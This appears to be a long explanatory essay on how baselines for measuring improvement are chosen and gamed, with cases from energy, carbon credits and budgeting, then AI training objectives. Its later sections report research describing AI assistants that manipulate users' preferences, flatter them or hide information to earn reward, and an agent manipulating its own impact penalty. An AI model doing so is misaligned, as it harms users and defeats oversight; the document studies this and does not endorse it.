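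The bargaining approach needs a fallback, an outcome that applies if the theories fail to agree. Theories don't really bargain, so nothing determines what that outcome would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including doing nothing, following a theory picked at random, and giving each theory the worst score it could get.

The choice of fallback can change the result. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is undecided between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Suppose he has equal confidence in both, and the fallback is each theory's worst available score. The table leaves out the exponents, which don't affect the order when they are equal.

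| Grant | All animals count | Only humans count | Product without the rat proposal | Product with the rat proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0 × 0 = 0 |

Adding the rat proposal lowers the fallback from (10, 0) to (−50, 0) and changes the winner from eradicating the disease to the cash grant, although the experiments would never be the best option under either theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see such effects as a reason to calculate the worst scores only from serious options, meaning those for which no other option is better under one theory and at least as good under the other.

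In 2019 they tentatively preferred a rival method, which puts the theories on a common scale and maximises the expected rating. The abstract of the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which method is better.

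## Can the baseline be manipulated?

In the grant-maker's case, anyone who could add the rat experiments to the list could change which grant wins. People who earn money or approval for an improvement $V-b$ can do something similar if they can influence the baseline $b$, and lowering $b$ is often much easier than raising $V$.

Suppose a contractor treats the lake and earns a fee for every point by which the index ends up above a baseline. The contractor could increase its fee without doing more for the lake in several ways:

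- make the starting point worse, by letting sewage into the lake just before the first measurement;
- make the forecast look worse, by predicting that the untreated lake would sink to 30 when 40 is more likely;
- make inaction really worse, by dismantling an old filter, so that the lake would collapse if nobody signed the contract;
- choose a favourable date or rule, such as a comparison that begins just after an algal bloom;
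- hold back, by stopping at 52 when it could reach 58, because this result will be the baseline for the next contract.

Dismantling the filter, unlike exaggerating the forecast, makes the gloomy forecast true, so an honest inspector would confirm that the lake now needs the contractor. Under Nash's bargaining solution, this tactic works because each side gains when the other's fallback gets worse.

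### Five days at a paper mill

A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, inflated its baseline over five working days and collected payments based on it for six months. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) describes the case in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). New England's grid operator was paying large customers to take less electricity from the grid. It measured each reduction against the customer's average use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on its first five business days in the scheme.

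The mill used about 95 megawatts and normally generated nearly all of it on site, so it bought little power from the grid that it could cut. On a consultant's advice, its managers turned the generator down during the measured hours. Purchases from the grid rose to 30–45 megawatts shortly before 7 each morning and fell back to 5–10 just after 6 each evening. The extra electricity cost about $120,000.

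The mill then went back to running its generator as usual and offered to "reduce" its use every working day. The operator paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened. The mill kept $2.84 million of this, and the consultant's firm and a middleman shared the rest.

The false baseline lasted because the operator's update rule excluded new readings from days on which it had accepted the customer's offer. The mill offered its reductions at the lowest permitted price, so the operator accepted them almost every day and almost none of the new readings counted.

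In the settlement, the mill admitted these facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. Its managers had repeatedly asked the consultant whether the plan was legitimate, and he had assured them that it was. FERC also pursued a second mill, Lincoln, over an inflated baseline. In that case, FERC's staff recommended a penalty of $4.4 million and the return of about $379,000.

### Gas made in order to be destroyed

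Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas with a very strong warming effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying it, and industrialised countries could use those credits to meet their own targets. The baseline assumed that the factory would release the gas.

Destroying the waste gas was extremely profitable, so factories had a reason to make more of it. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide cost less than €1, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. Nineteen projects received more than 540 million credits, about a third of all those the mechanism issued. Making and then destroying a tonne of the gas leaves the atmosphere unchanged, but the credits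 allow somebody else to emit more.

This is the same trick the lake contractor used with the filter. Once a factory has made the extra gas, it really would release that gas if nobody paid to have it destroyed.

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, describes the mechanism's safeguards meant to keep the baseline realistic. But Schneider (2011), in an evaluation with the same title, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported a similar pattern in the main product, HCFC-22. At several factories, yearly output matched the amount eligible for credits, whereas it had been lower or more variable before the credits were available. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the method.

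A factory's output can change for many reasons, so the timing alone is not conclusive. The evidence from Russia is stronger. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied plants in a related Kyoto scheme. Waste gas at two of them rose sharply between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that output of the main product did not rise to match. Higher sales therefore can't explain the extra gas. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then produced more gas than ever before.

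### Forests that were in less danger than forecast

REDD+ projects sell carbon credits for protecting tropical forest. Each project forecasts how much forest would disappear without it, and earns credits for the difference between that forecast and the actual loss. Projects usually extrapolate the forecast from past clearing in a nearby reference area.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked these forecasts in six countries. For each project, they combined unprotected areas into a *synthetic control*, a weighted average whose past deforestation closely matched the project's. They then compared later deforestation in the project and its control. They found evidence of reduced deforestation at only six of 26 sites. Eighteen projects had published enough data to compare credits. These projects could have generated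 up to 89 million credits by 2020 under their own forecasts, but 5.5 million, or about 6% of that, with the controls as the baseline.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for a retraction or heavy revision. Several of them have ties to the industry, including one who sits on an advisory group at Verra, which certified the projects. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) also rejected the findings.

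Some of their objections are serious. One project in the Congolese rainforest aimed to stop a logging concession from becoming active, yet none of its four comparison areas lay in a logging concession and three were mostly savanna. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the method, the results for seven projects reversed. They also found arithmetic errors, but correcting these raises the share of genuine credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%.

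*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one of two later studies that tested the main objections, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. West is a co-author, and his group did two of the evaluations. Of the 44 projects, 36 reduced deforestation, but together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much as the evaluations supported. The average ratio per project was 4.1. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* attributes much of the excess to nine projects that issued large numbers of credits.

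Swinfield and colleagues found that a European satellite dataset showed more deforestation inside the projects than the certified reports did, with a median loss of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. Critics had argued that global satellite data miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. Swinfield and colleagues could not repeat the check in the reference areas, because the projects had not published deforestation rates for those areas.

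The reference areas were also easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with. For one project in Peru, the average travel time was 13.8 hours in the reference area and 25.5 hours in the project. People clear accessible forest first, so a forecast based on the reference area would overstate the project's risk of deforestation.

The other main objection is that outside researchers overlook local threats, such as disputes over land, that led developers to choose a site. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. The 23 projects they studied claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as they estimated, although five claimed too little. Even a hidden factor three times as strong as travel time to the nearest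 town, the strongest factor they could measure, would leave six projects with exaggerated claims. Local threats may therefore explain some of the gaps, but probably not the overall pattern.

### One tax bill, two baselines

People can choose the rule of comparison openly. In 2025 the US Senate considered a bill to extend tax cuts from 2017, many of which were due to expire at the end of the year. The extension costs money when measured against *current law*, the usual baseline, because taxes would rise without the bill, but it costs nothing when measured against *current policy*, which assumes that existing tax rates continue.

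The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, calculated that the bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years measured against current law, but reduce them by about $0.5 trillion measured against current policy. The Senate voted 53 to 47 to uphold the use of current policy as the baseline. The choice mattered because the bill was moving under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but restricts increases in long-term deficits.

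Supporters had a reasonable argument, because the usual baseline treats tax cuts less generously than many large spending programs, which it assumes will continue after they formally expire. The problem is that Congress changed baselines between the two laws. It had measured the 2017 law against current law, so the official cost of the temporary cuts stopped when they expired. The extension was free when measured against current policy, so neither calculation counted the cost of the cuts' later years.

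Projects can similarly choose their start dates. West and colleagues note that many forest projects claimed start dates long before their certification, which allowed them to issue credits for earlier years as soon as they were certified.

### Holding back to keep the next target low

An agent can also keep future baselines low by performing worse now. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this in a 1980 paper, *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. A factory manager earns a bonus for each unit of output above a target, and the planner raises the next target whenever the factory beats the current one. The manager therefore has a reason not to beat the current target by much.

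Let $b$ be the bonus for each unit, here a sum of money and not a baseline, $\lambda$ the fraction of any excess that the planner adds to the next target, and $r$ the interest rate at which the manager discounts later bonuses. An extra unit this year earns $b$ now but raises every later target a little. Its net value to the manager is

$$b-\frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda}=\frac{b\,r}{r+\lambda}$$

Suppose the bonus is $6, the interest rate is 10% and the planner adds half of any excess to the next target. An extra unit raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25 and so on. The lost bonuses are worth $5 today, so the manager gains only $1 from the extra unit. A manager who wouldn't put in the effort for less than $2 won't make it, although the planner is offering $6.

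If the target is last year's output, the extra unit is worth about 55 cents to the manager, who gains $6 one year and loses $6 the next. The gain and loss would cancel, as in the telescoping sum from the earlier discussion of step-by-step rewards, but discounting the later loss leaves a small profit.

The ratchet effect also explains the rule that the Rumford mill exploited, which left days with accepted offers out of the baseline. If the grid operator had counted those days, a customer that really cut its use would have lowered its own baseline and earned less for the same effort later. Excluding them protected honest customers, but it also preserved a false baseline.

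### Gaming, honest error and selection

The evidence of intent differs greatly between these cases. The Rumford mill admitted following a plan to turn down its generator while the operator measured its baseline. Investigators have to infer the gas factories' motive from their output. For the forests, West and colleagues give three possible explanations: developers forecast badly, their baselines stayed fixed while conditions changed, or they inflated the figures to sell more credits.

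If the errors were honest and random, about as many forecasts should be too low as too high. Far more were too high. Gaming could produce this pattern, but so could *selection*, the tendency of some people to join a scheme more than others, even if nobody lied.

Without protection, one forest would lose 2 hectares a year and another would lose 18. A regulator who can't tell them apart gives both a baseline of 10, which is correct on average.

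| Forest | Real loss without protection | Baseline | Credits for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Beside a road | 18 | 10 | 0 |

The owner of the remote forest joins and earns 8 credits for doing nothing. The owner of the forest beside the road would have to save 8 hectares before earning any credits, so that owner stays out. None of the credits in the scheme then represents forest that the scheme saved, even though the regulator's average was right and both owners were honest.

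West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, think selection of this kind is a problem because developers know more about their sites than certifiers do. They also describe incompetence. In nine projects that tested their forecasting models against past deforestation, the best model scored 11.7%, and three scored below 1%.

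Other problems may produce more false credits than deliberate gaming does. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports that about 16% of carbon credits represent real reductions. The figure is 68% for HFC-23 projects, the best-known case of manipulation, and 25% for avoided deforestation. For wind power, it is not statistically different from zero. One likely reason is that investors would have built many of the wind farms anyway, which makes the credits false even if nobody manipulated the baseline. The study that Carbon Pulse described also found that some gas projects had received too few credits, perhaps enough to cancel out the excess elsewhere.

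Whether somebody cheated matters more for deciding on a penalty than for repairing the scheme, because a rule that punishes fraud does not correct errors or selection.

### Fixing the baseline early or measuring it later

Fixing the baseline in advance stops people from adjusting it once payments begin, but it prevents manipulation only if the measuring period is over before anyone knows it will count. The mill knew which five days would count, and Carbon Pulse reports that some gas factories increased production between 2001 and 2004, the period that set their baselines.

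A fixed baseline also goes out of date. REDD+ baselines typically lasted ten years. In the Brazilian Amazon, project developers set their baselines using the high deforestation rates from before 2004. Government policy reduced deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, so the projects received credit for part of that fall.

A matched comparison group avoids this problem, because a change in national policy affects the project and the comparison areas alike. Swinfield and colleagues consider such checks after the event necessary if credits are to represent real reductions. The method has several weaknesses:

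- A project may have no good match, as in the Congolese example.
- Somebody could damage the comparison areas on purpose to make the project look better.
- A project may drive loggers into the comparison areas, which has the same effect without any intent.
- A long project may outlast the unprotected forest that it is compared with.

The choice of method also leaves room for manipulation. If removing one filter can reverse a result, a developer can try several methods, report the most favorable result, and exaggerate almost as freely as with a forecast. West and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no single method of this kind is definitive. An obvious precaution is to fix the method in advance, even though the baseline itself comes later.

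Randomisation deals with selection more directly. If more forest owners apply than a scheme can pay, it can choose among them by lottery and use the others as the comparison group. Both groups then contain roughly the same proportion of owners with remote forests, so their low risk no longer counts as success. But a lottery needs many participants, so it can't help with a single tax bill. Losing the lottery may also change how owners behave. For example, they may clear land so that their forest looks more endangered when they next apply.

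### Taking the baseline out of the agent's hands

Having someone else set the baseline removes the most obvious conflict of interest, if that person is independent. In the voluntary carbon market, developers hire and pay their own auditors, and the bodies that write the standards usually collect a fee for each credit. West and colleagues suggested in 2023 that government agencies could set baselines for whole regions instead.

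California's forest scheme shows the limit of that approach. The regulator set the baselines using average carbon levels across large regions. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) recalculated them with averages that better reflected the local forest and estimated that 29.4% of the credits were excess. A regional average gives credits to owners whose land naturally holds more carbon than average, much like the owner of the remote forest. An independent estimate can also be overruled. The Congressional Budget Office supplied both figures for the tax bill, but the Senate decided which one to use.

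As of April 2026, according to the University of Cambridge, developers in the forest market had largely stopped using the first generation of REDD+ methods, but the replacement methods were not yet fully in place. Swinfield and colleagues regard independent assessors and stricter rules as essential but insufficient.

The most thorough defence is to make the baseline independent of anything the agent does. For the gas factories, Schneider proposed using a single emissions benchmark as the baseline instead of each factory's own waste. A factory would then earn nothing for waste gas above the benchmark. But a single benchmark will be too generous to some factories and too strict for others, and the factories it favours are the most likely to join.

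Weitzman's planner could likewise stop raising targets, which would restore the full $6 incentive. The planner would then have to ignore what the factory's output shows about its capacity, and might pay bonuses for years on a target that was far too easy.

Even with an independent baseline, an agent can manipulate the penalty if it can influence how the penalty measures distance from that baseline. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that an artificial agent can lower a penalty computed from its own future options by changing those options.

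## Can a series of improvements end somewhere worse?

If every step raises the same quantity, the last state must have more of it than the first. The lake's index can't rise every year and end up lower, because the yearly changes add up to the final level minus the starting level. The tuberculosis clinic could end up back where it started only because its rule was based on the number of patients who gained or lost, not the size of their gains and losses.

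Resetting the baseline to the present after each step misleads people only when their judgments of the individual steps don't add up to the overall change. They may miss losses too small to notice, value things differently depending on what they already have, or forget how things used to be. Their preferences may also change, so that they judge the last step by a different standard from the first.

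### Losses too small to feel

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he prefers to take the money. At 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would return all $10 million to switch the device off.

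The man prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Quinn thought these preferences were natural in the man's situation, although they go in a circle.

Critics reply that some of the steps must be bad for him, whatever he notices when he takes them. If the pain at setting 1,000 is worse than losing $10 million, the average step adds pain that is worse for him than losing the $10,000 he is paid to take it. Suppose, for example, that the pain at setting $n$ is as bad for him as losing $20n^2$ dollars.

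| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
| 750 | $7.5 million | $11.25 million | −$3.75 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

Up to setting 250, every step leaves him better off. The next one pays $10,000 and costs $10,020, and each later step is worse than the one before.

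A step can hurt him even if he can't notice it. If every setting felt exactly the same as the next, 0 would feel the same as 1,000, so some neighbouring settings must feel different even if he can't tell them apart side by side. He could detect the difference indirectly, by finding a third setting that he can distinguish from one of them but not from the other.

He could also compare each new setting with 0 instead of with the last one. He would then avoid the worst outcome, but he would still accept every setting up to nearly 500, where the pain cancels out almost all the money. With a fixed baseline, he can tell when he has become worse off than at the start, but not when he has passed the best point. To stop near 250, he has to compare a wide range of settings with one another.

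Quinn himself thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. When he gets there, though, he will still prefer to take one more step, and under the standard theory of rational choice, it is irrational to give up something one prefers, all things considered. Quinn thought the theory was wrong. A man who followed it would have the same reason to continue at each later setting.

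Tenenbaum and Raffman defend a similar conclusion using "vague projects", which have no definite point of completion. Living without serious pain is such a project. No single step ruins it, but enough steps together do, so anyone with this aim must at some point refuse a step that looks worthwhile by itself. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this gives no reason to revise the standard theory if the puzzle is only a version of the sorites, the paradox in which removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap.

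The dispute matters more for the theory of rationality than for the man's decision. On either view, he should stop well before setting 1,000, and he can't find the right place to stop by comparing each setting only with the one before it.

### Exchanges that go in a circle

If the critics are right, the self-torturer goes wrong by overlooking a drawback. People can also go wrong when they see every drawback clearly, if how much it matters to them depends on what they have at the time. In the theory of Tversky and Kahneman (1991), people judge goods as gains and losses from a reference point, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The reference point can move quickly. The students who refused to swap their mugs for chocolate had owned them for only a few minutes.

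Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, show that such a person may trade in a circle. In their numerical example, here with fish and loaves as the two goods, Ana's scores for changes in what she has are:

| Change | Fish | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gain two | 13 | 17 |
| Gain one | 12 | 9 |
| Lose one | −13 | −10 |
| Lose two | −14 | −18 |

She starts with 1 fish and 3 loaves. Swapping a loaf for a fish scores 12 − 10 = 2, so she accepts. She now has 2 of each. The same swap scores 2 again and leaves her with 3 fish and 1 loaf. Then somebody offers her 2 loaves for 2 fish. That scores 17 − 14 = 3, and accepting it takes her back to where she began.

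Each reference point taken alone gives a consistent ranking:

| What Ana has now | 1 fish, 3 loaves | 2 fish, 2 loaves | 3 fish, 1 loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fish, 3 loaves | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| 2 fish, 2 loaves | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 fish, 1 loaf | 3 | −4 | 0 |

At the start, Ana would have refused to go straight to 3 fish and 1 loaf, which scored −5. She got there through two exchanges that each scored 2. A trader who charged a small fee for every exchange could lead her round the circle repeatedly, and after each round she would have the same food and less money.

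Loss aversion alone is not enough to cause this. Suppose each fish Ana gained added a fixed amount to an exchange's score, each fish she lost subtracted a larger fixed amount, and the same held for loaves. Over a full circle she gains and loses equal numbers of each, so the scores would add up to less than zero. At least one exchange would then have a negative score, and she would refuse it.

The circle also requires *diminishing sensitivity* to losses: each further loss hurts less than the one before. Losing one fish takes 13 points from Ana, but losing two takes only 14. She therefore swaps two fish together for two loaves, although she would refuse to swap them one at a time because each swap would leave her 4 points worse off. Munro and Sugden conclude that circles are possible when diminishing sensitivity outweighs loss aversion.

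They point out another odd result of scoring only changes. If swapping a loaf for a fish scores 2 every time, Ana will keep swapping, given the chance, until she has no bread left. A more realistic theory would let the value of a loaf depend on whether it is her last.

Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people trade in circles for this reason. Their theory rules it out with a condition called *weak acyclicity*: if a person would willingly move from one bundle of goods to another through a series of exchanges, they must not strictly prefer the first bundle once they have the second. People might learn to satisfy this condition after losing money to traders, and a general reluctance to part with what they have would also prevent many circles.

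With this condition and some standard assumptions about preferences, Munro and Sugden prove that a person who keeps taking a reasonable share of the available gains reaches, or gets ever closer to, bundles they would not want to exchange once they had them. For one family of preferences, they also find a long-run utility function that never falls when the person accepts an exchange, so a series of improvements can't end lower on that scale than it began.

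### Forgetting what was there before

A single scale doesn't help if nobody remembers the earlier measurements. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this problem *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and to measure decline from there, so they didn't count earlier losses.

Suppose the lake's index falls from 80 to 60 during one generation. The next managers have known only 60 and celebrate when a clean-up raises it to 65. The index later falls to 45, and their successors raise it to 50. Both clean-ups were real improvements of 5 points, but the lake is now 30 points below where it began. The changes add up to that loss only when the two declines of 20 points are included.

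Researchers tested Pauly's idea by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. The oldest generation listed five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. A long career gives someone more chances of an exceptional day, which may explain part of that difference, but not why few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

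*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports a similar contrast at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. Among older beach-net fishers, 73% recognised that people had overfished one kind of shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. A manager who shared the beginners' view would see no need to restore the shark population.

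The pattern also occurs outside fishing. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages saw their environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 measures and younger people in nine, while the other 13 were unclear or conflicting. The result was most consistent for the depletion of natural resources, mainly fish, where older people had the higher baseline in 22 of 23 measures.

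This is good evidence that the generations see their surroundings differently, but weaker evidence about how much people forget. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. Some of the studies asked how much change people had noticed, and older people have had longer to notice it. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, although nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. Because every study interviewed people at only one point in time, none could show a population's baseline falling from one decade to the next.

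In principle, the remedy is a written record, which remains after a generation retires. Soga and Gaston describe efforts to reconstruct earlier conditions from historical and archaeological data, but they warn that giving people such information often has only a small and short-lived effect on what they think.

### Changing the person who judges

Old records can show what a lake was like, but not whether a change improved it if people now want something different. This problem is harder when the agent making the changes also influences what people want.

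Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her worries. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this might have horrified her at the start.

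To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of reinforcement learning. The reward function $R_\theta$ now depends on $\theta$, the person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change this state as well as the state of the world, with probabilities

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The same event can then have one score under the person's old preferences and another under their new ones. If no policy is best according to every cognitive state that could arise, the model alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

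In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him as he is or, if he has become a believer, returns him to his former self. Bob now values being shown the theories at −100, but as a believer he would value it at 100. Suppose that he values the system doing nothing at 0 in either case, and that the system acts five times.

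| Preferences used for scoring | Show the material every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −500 | 0 |
| His preferences at each step | 300 | 0 |
| His final preferences | 500 | 0 |

**Current preferences.** If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that moment, the system loses 100 once and then gains 100 four times. From the second step onward, every act is an improvement over idling by Bob's own standards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time have roughly this objective. They also study simple cases in which a person's preferences can change from one set to another but can't change back. They prove that in these cases an agent will always influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the new preferences allow a higher average reward.

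A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because the first step costs 100. But short-term planning fails in another of their examples. A system that ignores the future will always choose clickbait, which earns a click today but destroys the user's trust in later recommendations.

**Final preferences.** Scoring the whole sequence by Bob's final preferences ignores his earlier ones, so even a single step of manipulation can raise the score. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the common practice of training chatbots on people's judgements of answers they have already read. An answer can then win approval by flattering the reader or hiding information.

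**Initial preferences** protect Bob only if he starts as a sceptic. If he is already a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, even if he changes his mind. The paper calls this "lock-in". Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot with this objective might encourage a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when he signed up.

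Using people's initial preferences as the baseline does not remove every reason to influence them either. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy at every later step.

Two of the other proposals use an inaction baseline for the preferences themselves. One scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it gives no credit for helping someone develop further than they would have alone, and it still leads the system to turn the unhappy man into a poet. The other, stricter proposal forbids the system from altering the course of the person's preferences at all. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it permits is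 doing nothing.

A designer could also declare one set of preferences correct, such as those a person would have without certain biases. Somebody then has to choose that set, and satisfying those preferences may still lead the person away from them, as with the poet's ambition.

### Asking every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of their own that permits influence if it is good by every standard. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if

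$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total expected reward as scored by cognitive state $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing, and $\Theta$ is the set of all the states the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses one that no other passing policy beats for some states without losing to it for others.

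This is the Pareto improvement from welfare economics, with one person's possible selves in place of different people and inaction in place of the status quo. Like a unanimity rule, it has the drawback that any possible self can block a change. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The possible selves also include those that only the system's influence could bring about, so a more persuasive system may have more selves to satisfy and fewer policies to choose from. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

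They don't think a better formula would avoid the problem. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a man who dislikes exercise until somebody gets him into the habit, and most people would welcome that influence. Someone has to judge which changes of mind are legitimate, using information about how they happened that isn't in the scores. The examples, which are deliberately simple, prove that each objective can fail or become too cautious, but they don't measure how often that would happen with real users.

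### When the baseline never moves

Fixing the baseline permanently avoids most of these problems, but it ties later decisions to conditions that may no longer exist. Soga and Gaston note that people have altered some ecosystems so much that nobody can restore their original state. For those ecosystems, the old baseline still shows how much people have lost, but requiring plans to meet it would rule out every available plan.

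A fixed baseline can also become too easy to meet. If the managers promise never to let the lake fall below its starting value of 60 and then clean it up to 80, the promise still allows them to lose all 20 points. Raising the baseline to 80 would protect the gain. English regulators partly protect against both kinds of error by considering a lake's status in an older plan as well as the latest one.

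Combining old values with new ones is harder than combining old measurements with new ones. An index designed when people cared only about the lake's commercial catch would give no credit for water that is safe to swim in, and the lake's managers would have good reason to replace it. Alice's assistant could likewise describe her new attitude to fast food as a sign that she has outgrown her old standard. One difference is that the lake's managers can compare the two indexes and give reasons for the change, whereas the assistant changed Alice's mind because that made her easier to satisfy.

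## Which baselines do AI training and release rules use?

Companies that build language models use baselines at two stages. In training, they reward a model for answers that beat other answers and penalize it for departing from an earlier version of itself. Before a release, they may compare the danger from the new model with that from models and tools people already have.

### Better than the other answer

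Many models learn from people's choices between two answers to the same question. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, A has a 73% chance of being chosen, and the chance is the same if they score −5 and −6. How much better one answer is than the other can be inferred from the choices, but not whether either is good. Learning from these choices is therefore an improvement objective, with the other answer as the baseline.

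The missing level doesn't affect which answer to a given question scores highest, but it matters if a developer wants the model to decline when even its best answer is poor. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, people may still choose the less dangerous one. Its higher score isn't evidence that it is better than giving no answer.

Answers to checkable questions, such as mathematics problems, can be scored individually, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But a common training method, group relative policy optimization, turns these scores into comparisons. It samples several answers to a question and credits each with its score minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight are correct, each gets 0. The baseline is the model's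 own current performance, which rises as the model improves.

### A penalty for changing the model

The other baseline in training is the *reference policy*, an earlier version of the model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the standard objective for a question $x$:

$$J(\theta;x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right]$$

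Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $y$ is an answer, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a weight. This has the same form as an impact penalty, with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* as the deviation measure:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the new model gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. The divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically.

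Developers use the penalty to preserve what the model already does well and to discourage strange answers that exploit mistakes in the reward. A strong penalty also slows learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) tested this with models that had learned to write paths between points in a random network. Further training included some new pairs of points and left out some old ones. The models learned fewer of the new pairs when the penalty was stronger, but without any penalty they overfitted the training pairs and kept forgetting the old ones.

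The penalty may not be the only reason a model keeps its earlier skills. *Retaining by Doing* found that, across several tasks and models, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The paper emphasises a cause other than the penalty, namely that in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it has just produced.

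### Resetting the reference

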